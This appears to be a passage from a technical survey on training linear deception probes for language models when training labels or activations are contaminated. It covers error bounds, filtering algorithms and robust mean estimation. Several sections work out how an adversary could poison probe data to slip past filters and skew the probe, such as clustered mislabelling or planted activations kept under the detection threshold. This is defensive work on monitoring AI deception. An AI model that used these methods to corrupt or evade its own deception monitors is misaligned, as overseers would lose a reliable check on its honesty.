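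Testing the probe on held-out data will not resolve the ambiguity if the same process corrupted the held-out labels. Whichever answer the probe gives for the ambiguous group, it will not match half of that group's recorded labels. At η = 5%, the measured error is therefore about 5%, although the true error is either 0% or 10%.

The argument affects the threshold more than the ranking. If the probe scores the ambiguous responses above all the clearly honest ones and below all the clearly deceptive ones, its AUROC is 1 under both explanations, and only the correct threshold remains unknown. To damage the ranking, an adversary can make two groups ambiguous, one truly deceptive and one truly honest. At η = 25%, each group can hold 250 responses, and a probe that ranks the two groups in the wrong order has an AUROC of 0.75, even if it misclassifies half the data. Limits on classification error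 therefore do not directly give limits on AUROC, which most studies of deception probes report.

### Malicious noise

An adversary limited to malicious noise can't relabel clean examples, so to create the same ambiguity it has to match each clean example in the group with a bad one that has the same activation and the opposite label.

Let the group make up a fraction q of the clean distribution. Clean examples from the group appear in the training data at rate (1 − η)q, and the adversary supplies examples at rate η. The two labels become equally common when

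(1 − η)q = η, so q = η/(1 − η).

A fixed classifier may misclassify the whole group, which gives an error of η/(1 − η). Blanc and colleagues credit this limit to Kearns and Li. In the running example at η = 5%, the adversary's 50 examples cancel 50 of the 950 clean ones, for an error of about 5.3%. At η = 25%, they cancel 250 of 750, or a third. The limit is lower than 2η because reversing a label removes an example with the correct label and adds one with the wrong label, whereas planting an example only adds one with the wrong label.

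*Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (Shen, 2025) states the same limit in terms of the noise rate. A learner can guarantee an error of at most e only if the noise rate is no higher than e/(1 + e), so guaranteeing an error of at most 1% requires a noise rate below about 0.99%. This limit applies without assumptions about the data. Shen avoids it by assuming a wide margin between the classes and certain conditions on the distribution.

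Blanc worked out the best possible error for randomised classifiers under each kind of corruption. All the limits in the table are worst cases, approached with unlimited data.

| Training errors | Fixed classifier | At 5% | At 25% | Randomised classifier | At 5% | At 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial label noise | 2η | 10% | 50% | η | 5% | 25% |
| Malicious noise | η/(1 − η) | 5.3% | 33.3% | ½ · η/(1 − η) | 2.6% | 16.7% |
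| Bounded contamination, clean distribution known | 2η | 10% | 50% | η | 5% | 25% |
| Bounded contamination, clean distribution unknown | 2η | 10% | 50% | 3η/2 | 7.5% | 37.5% |

The last row shows how much error can result from not knowing what clean data looks like. If an adversary deletes every example of some kind, the learner can't detect the deletion from the remaining data, so it may be wrong on the entire deleted fraction η. Confusion among the remaining examples adds another η/2. Blanc proved that no algorithm can improve on the total of 3η/2 without information about the clean distribution.

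### How far the limits depend on repeated examples

The 2η limit for fixed classifiers depends on one activation making up a large share of the data. If the ambiguous group contains many different activations, a fixed classifier can flag a random half of them and pass the rest, so it is wrong on about half the group under either explanation. Blanc proved more generally that a fixed classifier can achieve nearly the same error as a randomised one when no point is heavily repeated.

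Two activations of 8,192 numbers will rarely be identical unless the same text appears twice, but activations that are merely close together can cause much the same problem for a linear probe. The probe divides the whole space with a single plane, so it can't assign labels arbitrarily within a group. Responses that share a prompt template may form a tight cluster, and most planes leave nearly all of such a cluster on one side. For an ordinary probe, the cluster then behaves much like one repeated activation, and 2η is the more realistic limit.

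### Minimising training error

The simplest way to achieve an error rate of 2η is to choose the classifier that disagrees with the fewest training labels. *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2026) explains why this works under bounded contamination. In the running example, where η = 5%, the true rule disagrees with at most the 50 examples that the adversary inserted. The best-fitting classifier therefore makes at most 50 training errors, but all of them may fall on clean examples. It may also misclassify all 50 clean examples that the adversary removed. It therefore makes at most 100 errors on the original 1,000 clean examples, a rate of 2η. On fresh data the bound becomes 2η + ε, where ε shrinks as the training set grows.

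The same count gives the malicious-noise limit, except that the adversary removes nothing, so the worst case is 50 errors on 950 clean examples. The limits are therefore tight for fixed classifiers, and the remaining problems are the amount of data and computing time required.

The amount of training data needed depends on the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. For linear probes with an adjustable threshold, the VC dimension is d + 1, or 8,193 for Llama-3.3-70B. The usual sample size for an extra error of ε is proportional to the VC dimension divided by ε². At ε = 0.1, that is about 819,000 examples, before multiplying by a constant.

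A set of 1,000 examples is far too small for the bound to give any information about fresh data. With so few examples, the best-fitting probe usually has zero training error whatever the labels. Compressing each activation to ten numbers would cut the requirement to roughly 1,100 examples, again ignoring the constant factor. The compressed activations would still have to separate honest from deceptive responses, and the developer would have to choose the compression without relying on the contaminated labels.

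### Why the search is hard

Without wrong labels, linear programming, a standard method, quickly finds a plane that separates the two classes. Each example is a constraint, and the method satisfies all of them at once. If 50 of 1,000 examples are wrong, the learner also has to identify which constraints to ignore, and there are about 10⁸⁵ possible sets of 50.

Finding the linear classifier with the fewest errors is NP-hard in the worst case, so a fast method for it would also give fast solutions to a large class of problems that have no known fast method. Those problems can be translated into sets of labelled points for which the plane with the fewest errors encodes the solution. A distribution-free algorithm has to succeed on every set of points, including these.

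Allowing the algorithm to output something other than a plane does not seem to help. According to Shen, under adversarial label noise with no assumption about the data, even guaranteeing a classifier slightly better than chance is computationally hard. Unlike the limits in the table, these hardness results rest partly on widely believed but unproved assumptions about computation.

The search is easy for 1,000 examples in 8,192 dimensions because a perfect fit almost always exists. It becomes hard again once there are enough examples for a good fit to indicate how the probe will perform on new data. Logistic regression avoids the search by minimising a smooth loss instead of counting errors, so the 2η guarantee does not apply to it.

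### Filtering the data before fitting

Efficient algorithms need an assumption about the clean data. *The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination* assumes that the clean distribution is hypercontractive. Klivans and colleagues define this to mean that there is a constant A such that, for every polynomial p of the activation's entries and every power r ≥ 2,

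E[|p(x)|^r] ≤ (A·r)^(ℓr) · (E[|p(x)|])^r,

where E denotes the average over clean examples and ℓ is the degree of the polynomial. The condition also requires each entry of the activation to have a finite average magnitude.

This condition means that a polynomial cannot be small on nearly all clean examples and enormous on a few. Consider a linear score that is 0 for 999 responses out of 1,000 and 1,000 for the last one. Its average is 1, but the average of its fourth power is a billion, so A must be at least 44. For a bell-shaped score, a small A is enough. Gaussian distributions satisfy the condition, as do all log-concave distributions, which have a single peak and tails that fall off at least exponentially.

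The algorithm fits a polynomial to the labels and classifies each example by the polynomial's sign. If an adversary can only reverse labels, this works without filtering, because each reversal has a limited effect on the fit. But any nonconstant polynomial becomes arbitrarily large somewhere far from the origin, so one planted activation far away can give even the correct polynomial a very large error. The algorithm therefore first removes examples that could have this effect.

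The filter searches for a low-degree polynomial that should be small on clean data but has a large average on the training data. It removes the examples where this polynomial exceeds a threshold, then repeats until it finds no such polynomial. In the version that Klivans and colleagues use, the share of training examples above the threshold must be at least twice the share of clean examples above it. If 4% of training examples and only 1% of clean examples are above the threshold, about three quarters of the removed examples are corrupted. Apart from a small initial loss, the filter removes at least as many corrupted examples as clean ones.

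Some planted examples survive filtering because they look ordinary, but this also means the correct polynomial cannot take extreme values on many of them, which limits their effect on the fit. The resulting classifier has error at most 2η + ε. This bound matches the limit for fixed classifiers, and achieving it does not require an NP-hard search.

The same filter handles heavy contamination, where an adversary adds any number of examples but deletes none. Let Q be the size of the whole training set divided by the number of clean examples. The learned classifier's error is then guaranteed to be at most Q times the lowest error that any classifier in the family achieves on the whole set, plus ε. In the malicious-noise example at η = 25%, the true rule errs on 250 of 1,000 examples and Q is 1,000/750, which gives an error of one third, as before. This result requires polynomials that bracket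 the true classifier from above and below, and for many families the computation takes far longer.

### Reaching η with a randomised classifier

Until 2026, no algorithm achieved an error of η + ε under bounded contamination. For each candidate for the true rule, Blanc's method estimates what fraction of the examples the adversary would have had to corrupt if that candidate were right. It then searches for one randomised classifier whose error against each candidate is no larger than that candidate's estimated fraction. For the true rule, this fraction is at most about η, so the classifier's error against the true rule is also at most about η. The method does not require knowing which candidate is true or the value of η.

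In the example with 100 ambiguous responses, both explanations require 5% corruption, and the coin toss errs on 5% under either one. An explanation that contradicts most of the labels would require far more corruption, so the classifier may often disagree with it.

Contradicted labels alone do not reveal deletions. For each candidate, Blanc's estimate therefore looks for a region F of the activation space that maximises

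(share of training examples that contradict the candidate or lie in F) − (share of clean examples that lie in F).

Suppose the insider swaps all 50 sandbagging responses for harmless fiction. If the clean data contains no such fiction, choosing F to cover it shows that at least 5% of the dataset is corrupt, regardless of how the examples are labelled. The learner can compare the dataset with the clean distribution only if it knows that distribution or has a reference sample of unlabelled examples that certainly come from it. It is uncertain whether such a sample exists for deception data.

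Blanc proved that a suitable classifier exists and that finding it takes a moderate amount of data, but the method has to search an enormous set of classifiers. Klivans and colleagues made the search efficient in September 2026. Their algorithm predicts by a weighted majority vote among candidate classifiers. In each round, it finds a candidate for which the current predictions do poorly relative to the corruption that candidate would require, and gives it more weight. For each prediction, the final classifier picks a round at random and uses that round's vote.

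"Efficient" here assumes a subroutine that finds the classifier with the fewest training errors, and finding that classifier is the NP-hard problem again. The proof uses (300/ε)⁴ rounds, about 81 trillion at ε = 0.1, and each round calls the subroutine once. For a linear probe with 8,192 entries, the reference sample would need about 245 million examples, not counting a constant factor.

Klivans and colleagues also give a version without the subroutine, which uses polynomials, repeats the filtering in every round and assumes hypercontractive data. Both versions can be turned into fixed classifiers if the clean distribution is Gaussian or log-concave and suitably scaled. For ε = 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, the construction cuts the space into slices that each contain at most 1/738 of the data. For each slice, it picks one of the learned classifiers at random and keeps that choice. The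 resulting classifier has error η + ε and makes no random choices at prediction time, but it is no longer a linear probe.

### Running times at the size of a real activation

For a linear rule and Gaussian data, the polynomial algorithm takes time of about d^(1/ε²), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors in the exponent. With d = 8,192 and ε = 0.1, this is

8,192¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10³⁹¹.

A computer that performed 10¹⁸ operations a second for the age of the universe would complete about 10³⁶. Even if the developer compressed each activation to ten numbers, the formula would give 10¹⁰⁰. Setting ε = 0.5 lowers the figure for full activations to about 4.5 × 10¹⁵, which is feasible, but an allowance of 50 percentage points makes the guarantee useless.

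The amount of data needed is also infeasible. The theorem requires at least (d + 1)^(4ℓ)/ε³ labelled examples, again ignoring constant factors. Even at degree ℓ = 1, which is too low to approximate a sharp threshold well, that is about 4.5 × 10¹⁸ examples.

A much faster algorithm with the same accuracy seems unlikely. Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues review the evidence for this in *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (2025), for the case where the noise is in the labels and every data entry is +1 or −1. Reducing the exponent from 1/ε² to a smaller power of 1/ε would yield a faster way to learn parities from noisy data, a problem researchers have long considered hard. In that problem, the learner has to find a hidden set of bits from noisy reports of whether their sum is odd or even.

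Chandrasekaran and colleagues obtained a running time polynomial in both d and 1/ε by accepting a weaker error bound of η^O(1) + ε. They assume that every combination of +1 and −1 entries is equally likely, which does not describe a language model's activations. The notation also conceals a small exponent. The proof for label noise gives 1/25, although the researchers think they could improve it. Ignoring the constant factor, at η = 5% the bound is

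0.05^(1/25) ≈ 0.89,

which is worse than chance. To bring this term below 50%, η would have to be less than about 3 in 100 million. The result matters to theorists because it shows that polynomial time is possible on this kind of data, but it provides no useful guarantee for a dataset with 5% contamination.

Shen lists polynomial-time algorithms whose error is at most a constant multiple of η when the clean data is Gaussian or log-concave. Some of them tolerate nasty noise. These guarantees are useful only if the constant is small. At η = 5%, a bound of 3η would limit the error to 15%, but a bound of 10η would allow 50%.

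### What a bound on average error leaves open

All these results bound the classification error, which counts every example equally. This makes it a poor measure of a probe for something rare. If 1% of a model's traffic is deceptive, a probe that never flags anything has an error of only 1%.

Of 100,000 such responses, 1,000 are deceptive. An error bound of 10% allows 10,000 mistakes, enough to miss every deceptive response and raise 9,000 false alarms. The bound would have to be 0.1% or lower to ensure that the probe catches at least 90% of the deceptive responses. With a guarantee of 2η, the contamination rate η could be at most 0.05%, or one wrong example in 2,000. The running example has only 1,000 examples, so a single wrong label would exceed that rate.

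Training on equal numbers of honest and deceptive responses improves the guarantee, because the overall error rate is then the average of the miss rate and the false positive rate. If the overall error rate is at most 10%, the probe misses at most 20% of deceptive responses. But the false positive rate could instead be as high as 20%, which in the traffic above would produce 19,800 false alarms and at most 1,000 correct ones. At η = 25% the bound is 50%, which a probe that flags nothing meets even on balanced data.

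Balanced training data also makes it harder for an adversary to mislabel every deceptive response. A sample of 1,000 responses drawn directly from the traffic would include about ten deceptive ones, and an adversary who could reverse 1% of the labels could mark all ten as honest.

The theorems bound the error at the threshold the algorithm chose. If that threshold is then reset on ordinary chat, as in Apollo's recipe, they do not directly guarantee how many lies the probe will catch.

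A probe can also have low average error and still fail on a particular kind of deception. If sandbagging makes up 5% of the clean data, a probe can miss all of it and still satisfy a 10% bound on average error. The failure can be even narrower. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that one crafted training example can control a linear model's output on chosen inputs while the model keeps its ordinary accuracy.

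## Class averages and robust mean estimation

A difference-of-means probe gets its direction from the difference between two class averages. Contamination can harm that direction only by moving an average, so the harm is easy to calculate. Label errors unrelated to a response's content shrink the difference without changing its direction. Errors concentrated in one type of response can change the direction, and so can a group of planted activations. Robust mean estimators limit the effect of planted activations, but their guarantees require far more data than deception datasets usually contain.

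### Random errors shorten the direction

Suppose that a share α of the responses labelled deceptive are really honest, and a share β of those labelled honest are really deceptive. Suppose also that the mislabelled responses are a random sample of their true class. The average activation of each labelled pile is then a mixture of the two true averages:

"deceptive" pile: (1 − α)μ_deceptive + αμ_honest

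"honest" pile: (1 − β)μ_honest + βμ_deceptive

Subtracting one from the other gives

(1 − α − β)(μ_deceptive − μ_honest).

The measured difference is the true difference multiplied by a factor that is positive as long as α + β is below 1. Under that condition, the probe points in the right direction. All its scores shrink by this factor, so the AUROC stays the same apart from sampling noise.

In the running example, if 5% of the labels in each class flip at random, α and β are both 5% and the difference between the class averages keeps 90% of its length. At 25%, it keeps half. If all 250 errors in the 25% case are instead honest responses labeled deceptive, the "deceptive" class grows to 750 responses and the difference keeps two thirds of its length. Half of the honest responses then have the wrong label, but α is one third because honest responses make up a third of the "deceptive" class.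 *Sparse Robust Classification via the Kernel Mean* (2015), which describes contaminated data in the same way, cautions against confusing α and β with the rates at which labels flip.

The threshold is less robust than the direction. A threshold halfway between the two measured averages moves towards the honest side by (α − β)/2 of the distance between the classes. It doesn't move if α and β are equal, but 250 errors, all on honest responses, move it by a sixth of the distance. If each class's scores are normally distributed and the true averages are 3 standard deviations apart, that shift raises the false positive rate from 6.7% to 15.9% and lowers the miss rate from 6.7% to 2.3%.

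A developer who sets the threshold by the false positive rate on the contaminated honest pile can do much worse. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) points out that a false positive rate measured on contaminated data generally differs from the true one. Suppose that 5% of the "honest" pile is really deceptive, and the developer sets the threshold at the score that 1% of the pile exceeds. With the same bell-shaped scores, nearly all of that 1% are deceptive responses. The true false positive rate is below 0.01%, and the probe catches only 20% of lies instead of 75%. Apollo's recipe avoids this by setting the threshold on a separate set of ordinary chat, provided the chat contains no deception.

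The derivation also relies on averaging each pile separately. Some methods instead average y·x over the whole dataset, where y is +1 for "deceptive" and −1 for "honest". Let p₊ be the chance that a deceptive response gets the wrong label and p₋ the chance that an honest one does. If these differ, the average gains an extra term, (p₋ − p₊) times the overall mean activation, which can turn the direction. *Loss factorization, weakly supervised learning and label noise robustness* (2016) gives a correction for known flip rates, which replaces each label y with

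(y − (p₋ − p₊)) / (1 − p₋ − p₊).

Subtracting the overall mean from every activation beforehand also removes the extra term.

Minimising a loss that is linear in the score, with a penalty on large weights, gives this average as the probe's direction. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) shows that standard convex losses approach the same solution as the penalty grows. Strong regularisation therefore gives most standard linear classifiers some of this robustness to random label flips.

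### Linear discriminant analysis

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) accounts for how activations vary within each class by giving less weight to directions in which they vary a lot for reasons unrelated to deception. If both classes have the same covariance matrix Σ, which records the variance of each entry and how the entries vary together, the best direction is Σ⁻¹g, where g = μ_deceptive − μ_honest.

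Random label errors make each pile more spread out, but only along the line between the two class averages. The measured covariance becomes Σ + a·ggᵀ for some positive number a, which for balanced classes and symmetric flips is η(1 − η). A standard identity for inverting such a matrix gives

(Σ + a·ggᵀ)⁻¹g = Σ⁻¹g / (1 + a·gᵀΣ⁻¹g).

The denominator is positive, so the vector's direction is again correct and only its length changes. *Classification with imperfect training labels* (2018) proves this for Gaussian classes, symmetric flips and unlimited data. The position of the plane is also correct when the classes are equally common, but otherwise it is correct only at one particular distance between the classes.

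With 1,000 examples and 8,192 dimensions, the measured covariance matrix Σ has no inverse, so a developer has to add a multiple of the identity matrix, λI. The earlier identity still holds with Σ + λI in place of Σ, so contamination doesn't change the regularised direction either. But the covariance matrix has about 33.6 million distinct entries, and 1,000 examples are too few to estimate most of them well.

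### The cost in data

Shortening the direction makes sampling noise matter more. An average of n activations misses the true average by an amount proportional to 1/√n. Symmetric flips at rate η multiply the signal by 1 − 2η and leave this noise almost unchanged, so keeping the same ratio of signal to noise takes

1/(1 − 2η)²

times as much data. That is 1.2 times as much at 5%, 1.6 times at 10%, 4 times at 25% and 25 times at 40%. *Classification with imperfect training labels* derives the same factor for the variance of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which assigns an example to the majority class among the most similar training examples. At η = 25%, the 1,000 responses in the running example are worth about 250 correctly labelled ones.

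The loss can be noticeable in 8,192 dimensions. Suppose each activation entry varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, and the class averages are 5 apart. With 500 correctly labelled responses per class, sampling noise puts the measured direction about 49° from the true one. The AUROC is still 0.99, because the noise is mostly in directions that don't matter for telling the classes apart. With 25% random flips, the angle grows to 66° and the AUROC falls to 0.92. Collecting 2,000 responses per class at the same flip rate brings them back to about 49° and 0.99. The entries of real activations are correlated, so the sizes of these effects would differ.

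### Clustered errors turn the direction

The derivation fails when the mislabelled responses differ from the rest of their class. Suppose half of the responses in each class are fiction, and only two features of the activations matter, one for deception and one for fiction. A labelling script marks all fiction as deceptive, including the 250 honest stories, which gives a contamination rate of 25%.

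| Responses | Number | Deception feature | Fiction feature | Label | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, honest | 250 | 0 | 0 | honest | 0 |
| Ordinary, deceptive | 250 | 2 | 0 | deceptive | 2 |
| Fiction, honest | 250 | 0 | 4 | deceptive | 8 |
| Fiction, deceptive | 250 | 2 | 4 | deceptive | 10 |

With correct labels, the class averages are (2, 2) and (0, 2). Their difference is (2, 0), so the probe's score doesn't depend on whether the text is fiction. With the script's labels, the averages are (1.33, 2.67) and (0, 0). Their difference is (1.33, 2.67), or (1, 2) after rescaling, which is 63° from the true direction. The probe then gives honest fiction a much higher score than ordinary lies, and its AUROC falls from 1 to 0.75.

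If the same number of errors had fallen on honest responses at random, the difference would have been (1.33, 0). The deception feature shrinks by the same amount in both cases, but clustered errors also add the fiction feature. If the script mislabels only 50 of the honest stories, so that η = 5%, the direction turns by about 13° and the ranking remains perfect in this idealised example.

Clustered errors turn the direction only if one kind of mislabelling is more common than the other within the cluster. Suppose that all 250 errors are in fiction, but half are honest stories labelled deceptive and half are deceptive stories labelled honest. Both classes then contain the same amount of fiction, and the difference between their averages is (1, 0), which is shorter but points the right way. Errors in scripted labels are often lopsided. In the harm-pressure data, for example, the checker disputed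 far more "lie" labels than "honest" ones.

*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) gives the general formula for the case where the chance of a flipped label depends on the example. The "deceptive" average weights each response by its chance of receiving that label, so it shifts towards the types of honest response that are most often mislabelled. On real activations, Anderson and colleagues found that swapped labels mostly shortened the difference-of-means vector, while coordinated corruption changed its direction.

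### Why simple averages and medians fail against planted data

An attacker who can choose activations as well as labels can do more damage. Moving one of 500 activations by a distance R moves their average by R/500, and R has no limit. The breakdown point of an estimator is the smallest contaminated fraction that can push its estimate arbitrarily far. According to *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017), the average of N points has a breakdown point of 1/(N + 1), the worst possible value.

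A developer can discard activations that are very far from the rest, but in high dimensions the bad activations that remain can still move the average a lot. If each of 8,192 entries varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, a typical clean activation is about √8,192 ≈ 90.5 from the average, even though it is only about 1 away along any particular direction. The attacker can place every bad activation 90.5 away in the same direction. Each is then a normal distance from the centre, but together they move the average by 90.5η, where η now means the contaminated fraction of the activations being averaged. That is 4.5 at η = 5% and 22.6 at 25%. *All-In-One Robust Estimator of the Gaussian Mean* (2020) describes such outliers as individually harmless but strong in their joint effect.

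For a single number, the median is a good defence, because an attacker who controls 5% of the points can only push it to a nearby percentile. For activations, taking the median of each entry separately can do worse than the plain average, as it does in the following example. Suppose the attacker plants activations in which every entry is 1 above its true average, so that their distance from the centre is again 90.5. Each median rises until half of all the points lie below it, which for bell-shaped data is a rise of 0.066 at η = 5% and 0.43 at 25%. These small errors occur in all 8,192 entries, so the total distance is 0.066 × 90.5 ≈ 6.0, or 39 at 25%. With 100 entries, the totals would have been 0.66 and 4.3.

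The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data points, can also have an error proportional to η√d (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019, *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*). The Tukey median avoids this by choosing a point that is central along every direction. Its error on Gaussian data is proportional to η and doesn't grow with d, but computing it is NP-hard in general.

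### The filter algorithm

In 2016, two groups published the first efficient algorithms that avoid this problem. The filter from one group, Diakonikolas, Kamath and four others, is now the standard example. It uses the fact that outliers cannot move an average far without also increasing the variance in the same direction.

Suppose that a fraction η of the points moves the average by m along some direction. Those points must lie about m/η away along it, on average. The average of the squares is at least the square of the average, so they add at least

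η · (m/η)² = m²/η

to the variance in that direction. To move the average by 1 standard deviation with 5% of the points, an attacker has to put them about 20 standard deviations out, which adds 20 to a variance that should be 1. To move it by only 0.05, the points can sit 1 standard deviation out and add 0.05, which is hard to notice. Small shifts therefore escape detection and large ones don't.

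The outliers may be impossible to identify one by one, but the direction in which they act together is easy to find. It is close to the direction of greatest variance, which standard software computes as the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, describe the algorithm as a loop:

1. Compute the average and covariance of the remaining points.
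2. Find the direction of greatest variance.
3. If the variance there is no larger than clean data would produce, stop and return the average.
4. Otherwise, measure how far each point lies from the average along that direction.
5. Find a distance beyond which there are many more points than clean data would have, remove the points beyond it, and start again.

Suppose an attacker has planted 25 of the 500 activations labelled deceptive, each 20 standard deviations (of the clean data) from the clean average along one direction. They move the average by 1 standard deviation and raise the variance in that direction from 1 to about 20. A clean Gaussian sample of this size should have almost no points more than 5 standard deviations from the measured average, but this one has 25. The filter removes them, the variance returns to about 1, and the algorithm stops. If the attacker had placed the 25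 points only 2 standard deviations out, the variance would have been about 1.14. The filter might have left them in, but they would have moved the average by only 0.1 standard deviations.

The algorithm sometimes removes clean points, and the proof allows for that. In the version Diakonikolas and Kane analyse for Gaussian data, at least two thirds of the points it removes in each round are outliers, so the dataset gets cleaner every time. The proof also requires the clean data to be stable, which means that deleting any small fraction of it would barely change the average or the variance in any direction. This condition protects the estimate against an adversary who deletes examples.

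If the clean data may have heavy tails, a fixed cut-off no longer works, because some clean points will also lie far from the mean. The filter then removes points at random, with a probability that grows with their squared distance along the suspicious direction, or reduces each point's weight in proportion. In expectation, random removal still removes at least as many outliers as clean points.

The cut-off needs tuning in practice. Diakonikolas and colleagues found that a direct implementation of their theory often removed no outliers. So they measured distances from the median instead of the average, and adjusted the cut-off until the filter removed between 0.5 and 1.5 times the expected fraction of outliers. In tests on synthetic Gaussian data with 10% contamination and 100 to 400 dimensions, the filter's error was almost identical to that of averaging only the clean points. The errors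 of the plain average and the geometric median grew with the dimension. These tests used 100,000 to 400,000 points.

In a test on genetic data from Europeans, the filter removed most of the planted points, but also the data of some real people from Eastern Europe and Turkey. The dataset had only four people from Turkey, so they looked like outliers. Filtering a deception dataset could likewise remove the few examples of an unusual kind of lie, and the resulting probe might be worse at catching that kind.

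### Error bounds and the breakdown point

The filter's error depends on the tails of the clean data. If the variance is at most σ² in every direction, the error is at most a constant times σ√η. If the data is Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction, or has tails no heavier than that Gaussian's, the bound improves to a constant times η√ln(1/η). The table omits the filter's constants.

| Method and clean data | Error | At η = 5% | At η = 25% |
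|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average, bad points at normal distance, d = 8,192 | η√d | 4.5 | 22.6 |
| Median of each entry, Gaussian data, d = 8,192 | grows as √d | 6.0 | 39 |
| Filter, variance at most σ² | σ√η | 0.22σ | 0.50σ |
| Filter, Gaussian or lighter tails, variance 1 | η√ln(1/η) | 0.09 | 0.29 |

If the class averages are 5 apart, an error of 0.09 in each can turn the probe's direction by about 2°, and an error of 0.22 by about 5°. If the constants are modest, the damage to the probe would be negligible.

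No method can improve on these bounds by more than a constant factor under the same tail assumptions, partly because an adversary can delete rare extreme points without the learner noticing. For exactly Gaussian data, the smallest achievable error is proportional to η, slightly lower than the filter's bound. Diakonikolas and Kane cite evidence that no efficient algorithm can close this gap when the adversary can delete points as well as add them.

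The proofs for the standard filter assume that η is below some small constant, so they may not cover 25%. The best possible breakdown point for this problem is one half. Chen, Sridharan and Steurer (2024), in *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares*, explain that at η = ½ an adversary can make the bad half look like a clean sample with a different average, and nobody can tell which half is real. Their algorithm works at every rate below that and has an error of at most a constant times

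σ√(η/(1 − 2η)) + σ√(d/n).

Without the constant, the first term is 0.24σ at 5% contamination, 0.71σ at 25%, 1.4σ at 40% and 4.9σ at 49%. Other researchers had already modified the filter to tolerate any contamination rate below one half, but with larger errors near that limit. *All-In-One Robust Estimator of the Gaussian Mean* gives another efficient method, which breaks down at about 28%.

A probe needs two averages, one for each class, and the breakdown point applies to each class separately. An adversary who can replace 25% of 1,000 examples can put all 250 replacements among the 500 labelled deceptive. Half of that class is then fake, and every guarantee of this kind fails. For a balanced dataset, the guarantees therefore fail once overall contamination reaches 25%. At an overall rate of 5%, the developer should allow for 10% in either class.

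Robust averaging also does little for the fiction example. The honest pile's average is wrong because the honest fiction is missing. The 250 ordinary honest responses in the pile are all labelled correctly, so an estimator has nothing to remove. The "deceptive" pile contains 250 mislabelled honest stories, 250 deceptive stories and 250 ordinary lies. An estimator that looks for a minority of unusual points could well remove the ordinary lies, because only they lack the fiction feature.

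### Far more data than dimensions

The Gaussian guarantee requires a number of examples proportional to d/η². At d = 8,192 and η = 10%, this is about 820,000 per class, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, but the running example has 500. The requirement rises to 3.3 million at η = 5% and falls to 131,000 at 25%. Cleaner data requires more examples because the guaranteed error is smaller. The bounded-variance guarantee is weaker and needs about d/η examples, or 82,000 at 10%.

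Sampling error, rather than outliers, is the main reason for these numbers. Even without contamination, the average of n Gaussian activations with d entries differs from the true average by about √(d/n). For 500 activations with 8,192 entries, this is 4.0, far above the bounds in the table. No method of removing outliers can be expected to do better than the average of the clean points.

The sampling error is smaller if the activations vary mainly in a few directions. It is √(Tr(Σ)/n), where Tr(Σ) is the sum of the variances of all the entries. Dividing Tr(Σ) by the largest variance in any direction gives the effective dimension. If the effective dimension were 100 instead of 8,192, the sampling error with 500 examples would be about 0.45 times the largest standard deviation. *Outlier Robust Mean Estimation with Subgaussian Rates via Stability* (2020) proves that the filter works for general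 covariance matrices and comes close to the accuracy possible with Gaussian data.

With too little data, the original filter can be worse than no filter. Anderson and Phillips (2025), in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*, tested it on Gaussian data with 500 points (n), 500 dimensions (d) and 10% contamination. The plain average had an error of 2.5, and the filter 13.5. In a sample this small, the largest sample variance in any direction is about (1 + √(d/n))² = 4, even when all the points are clean and the true variance is 1. The filter's stopping threshold was 1.7, so it kept removing good points.

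Their remedy is to raise the threshold to

(1 + √(d/n) + 10/√n)²,

which allows for sampling noise. This reduced the error to 1.07, roughly what the clean points alone would give. With 200 points the original filter had an error of 17.1, the corrected one 1.7 and the plain average 2.7.

For 500 activations with 8,192 entries each, the corrected threshold is about 30, although d/n is slightly above the limit of 16 in their proof. By the formula m²/η, 5% of the points could then move the average by about 1.2 standard deviations without triggering the filter. That is less than the sampling error of 4.0, but sampling error points in a random direction. An attacker could aim the shift towards a feature such as fiction, which could do more harm than the size of the shift suggests.

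The filter and most of its relatives also need a value for η. Anderson and Phillips found that the best methods were not very sensitive to this value as long as it was at least the true rate. For deception data, a developer would have to base it on audits whose error rates are uncertain.

### The Lee-Valiant estimator

A simpler method comes from work on a different problem. Lee and Valiant (2022), in *Optimal Sub-Gaussian Mean Estimation in Very High Dimensions*, wanted an accurate average for data that is clean but has heavy tails, where a few genuine extreme points can distort the result. Their estimator has three steps:

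1. Estimate a rough centre κ from part of the data. Split these points into groups, average each group, and take the median of the group averages for each entry.
2. Among the remaining points, find the t points farthest from κ and ignore them.
3. Average the displacements of the other points from κ and add the result to κ.

In the last step, Lee and Valiant divide by the total number of points, so the ignored points count as if they were at κ. Anderson and Phillips also tried a simplified version that averages only the points it keeps, and it did slightly better.

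Lee and Valiant's estimator runs in linear time and doesn't need a covariance matrix, but its theorem doesn't cover adversaries or 8,192-dimensional activations. Even with the most generous settings allowed, the theorem requires about 28 billion examples and an effective dimension of about 118 million, and the effective dimension can't exceed the activations' actual dimension. Lee and Valiant did not try to reduce the theorem's constants.

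Anderson and Phillips replaced them with practical values. They split half of the data into ten groups to compute the rough centre, and set t to the expected number of bad points. For 500 activations at η = 5%, the method would compute a centre from 250, discard the 25 points in the other half that are farthest from it, and average the remaining 225.

The method uses only each point's distance from the centre, so it can remove junk that lies far from everything else but may miss a tight group at a normal distance, which the filter handles well. In one of Anderson and Phillips's tests with such a group, the method did little better than the plain average. Its advantage is that it makes no assumption about the variance of clean data, and on real activations Anderson and colleagues found it more consistently effective than the other robust estimators they tried.

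## Logistic and hinge-loss probes under contamination

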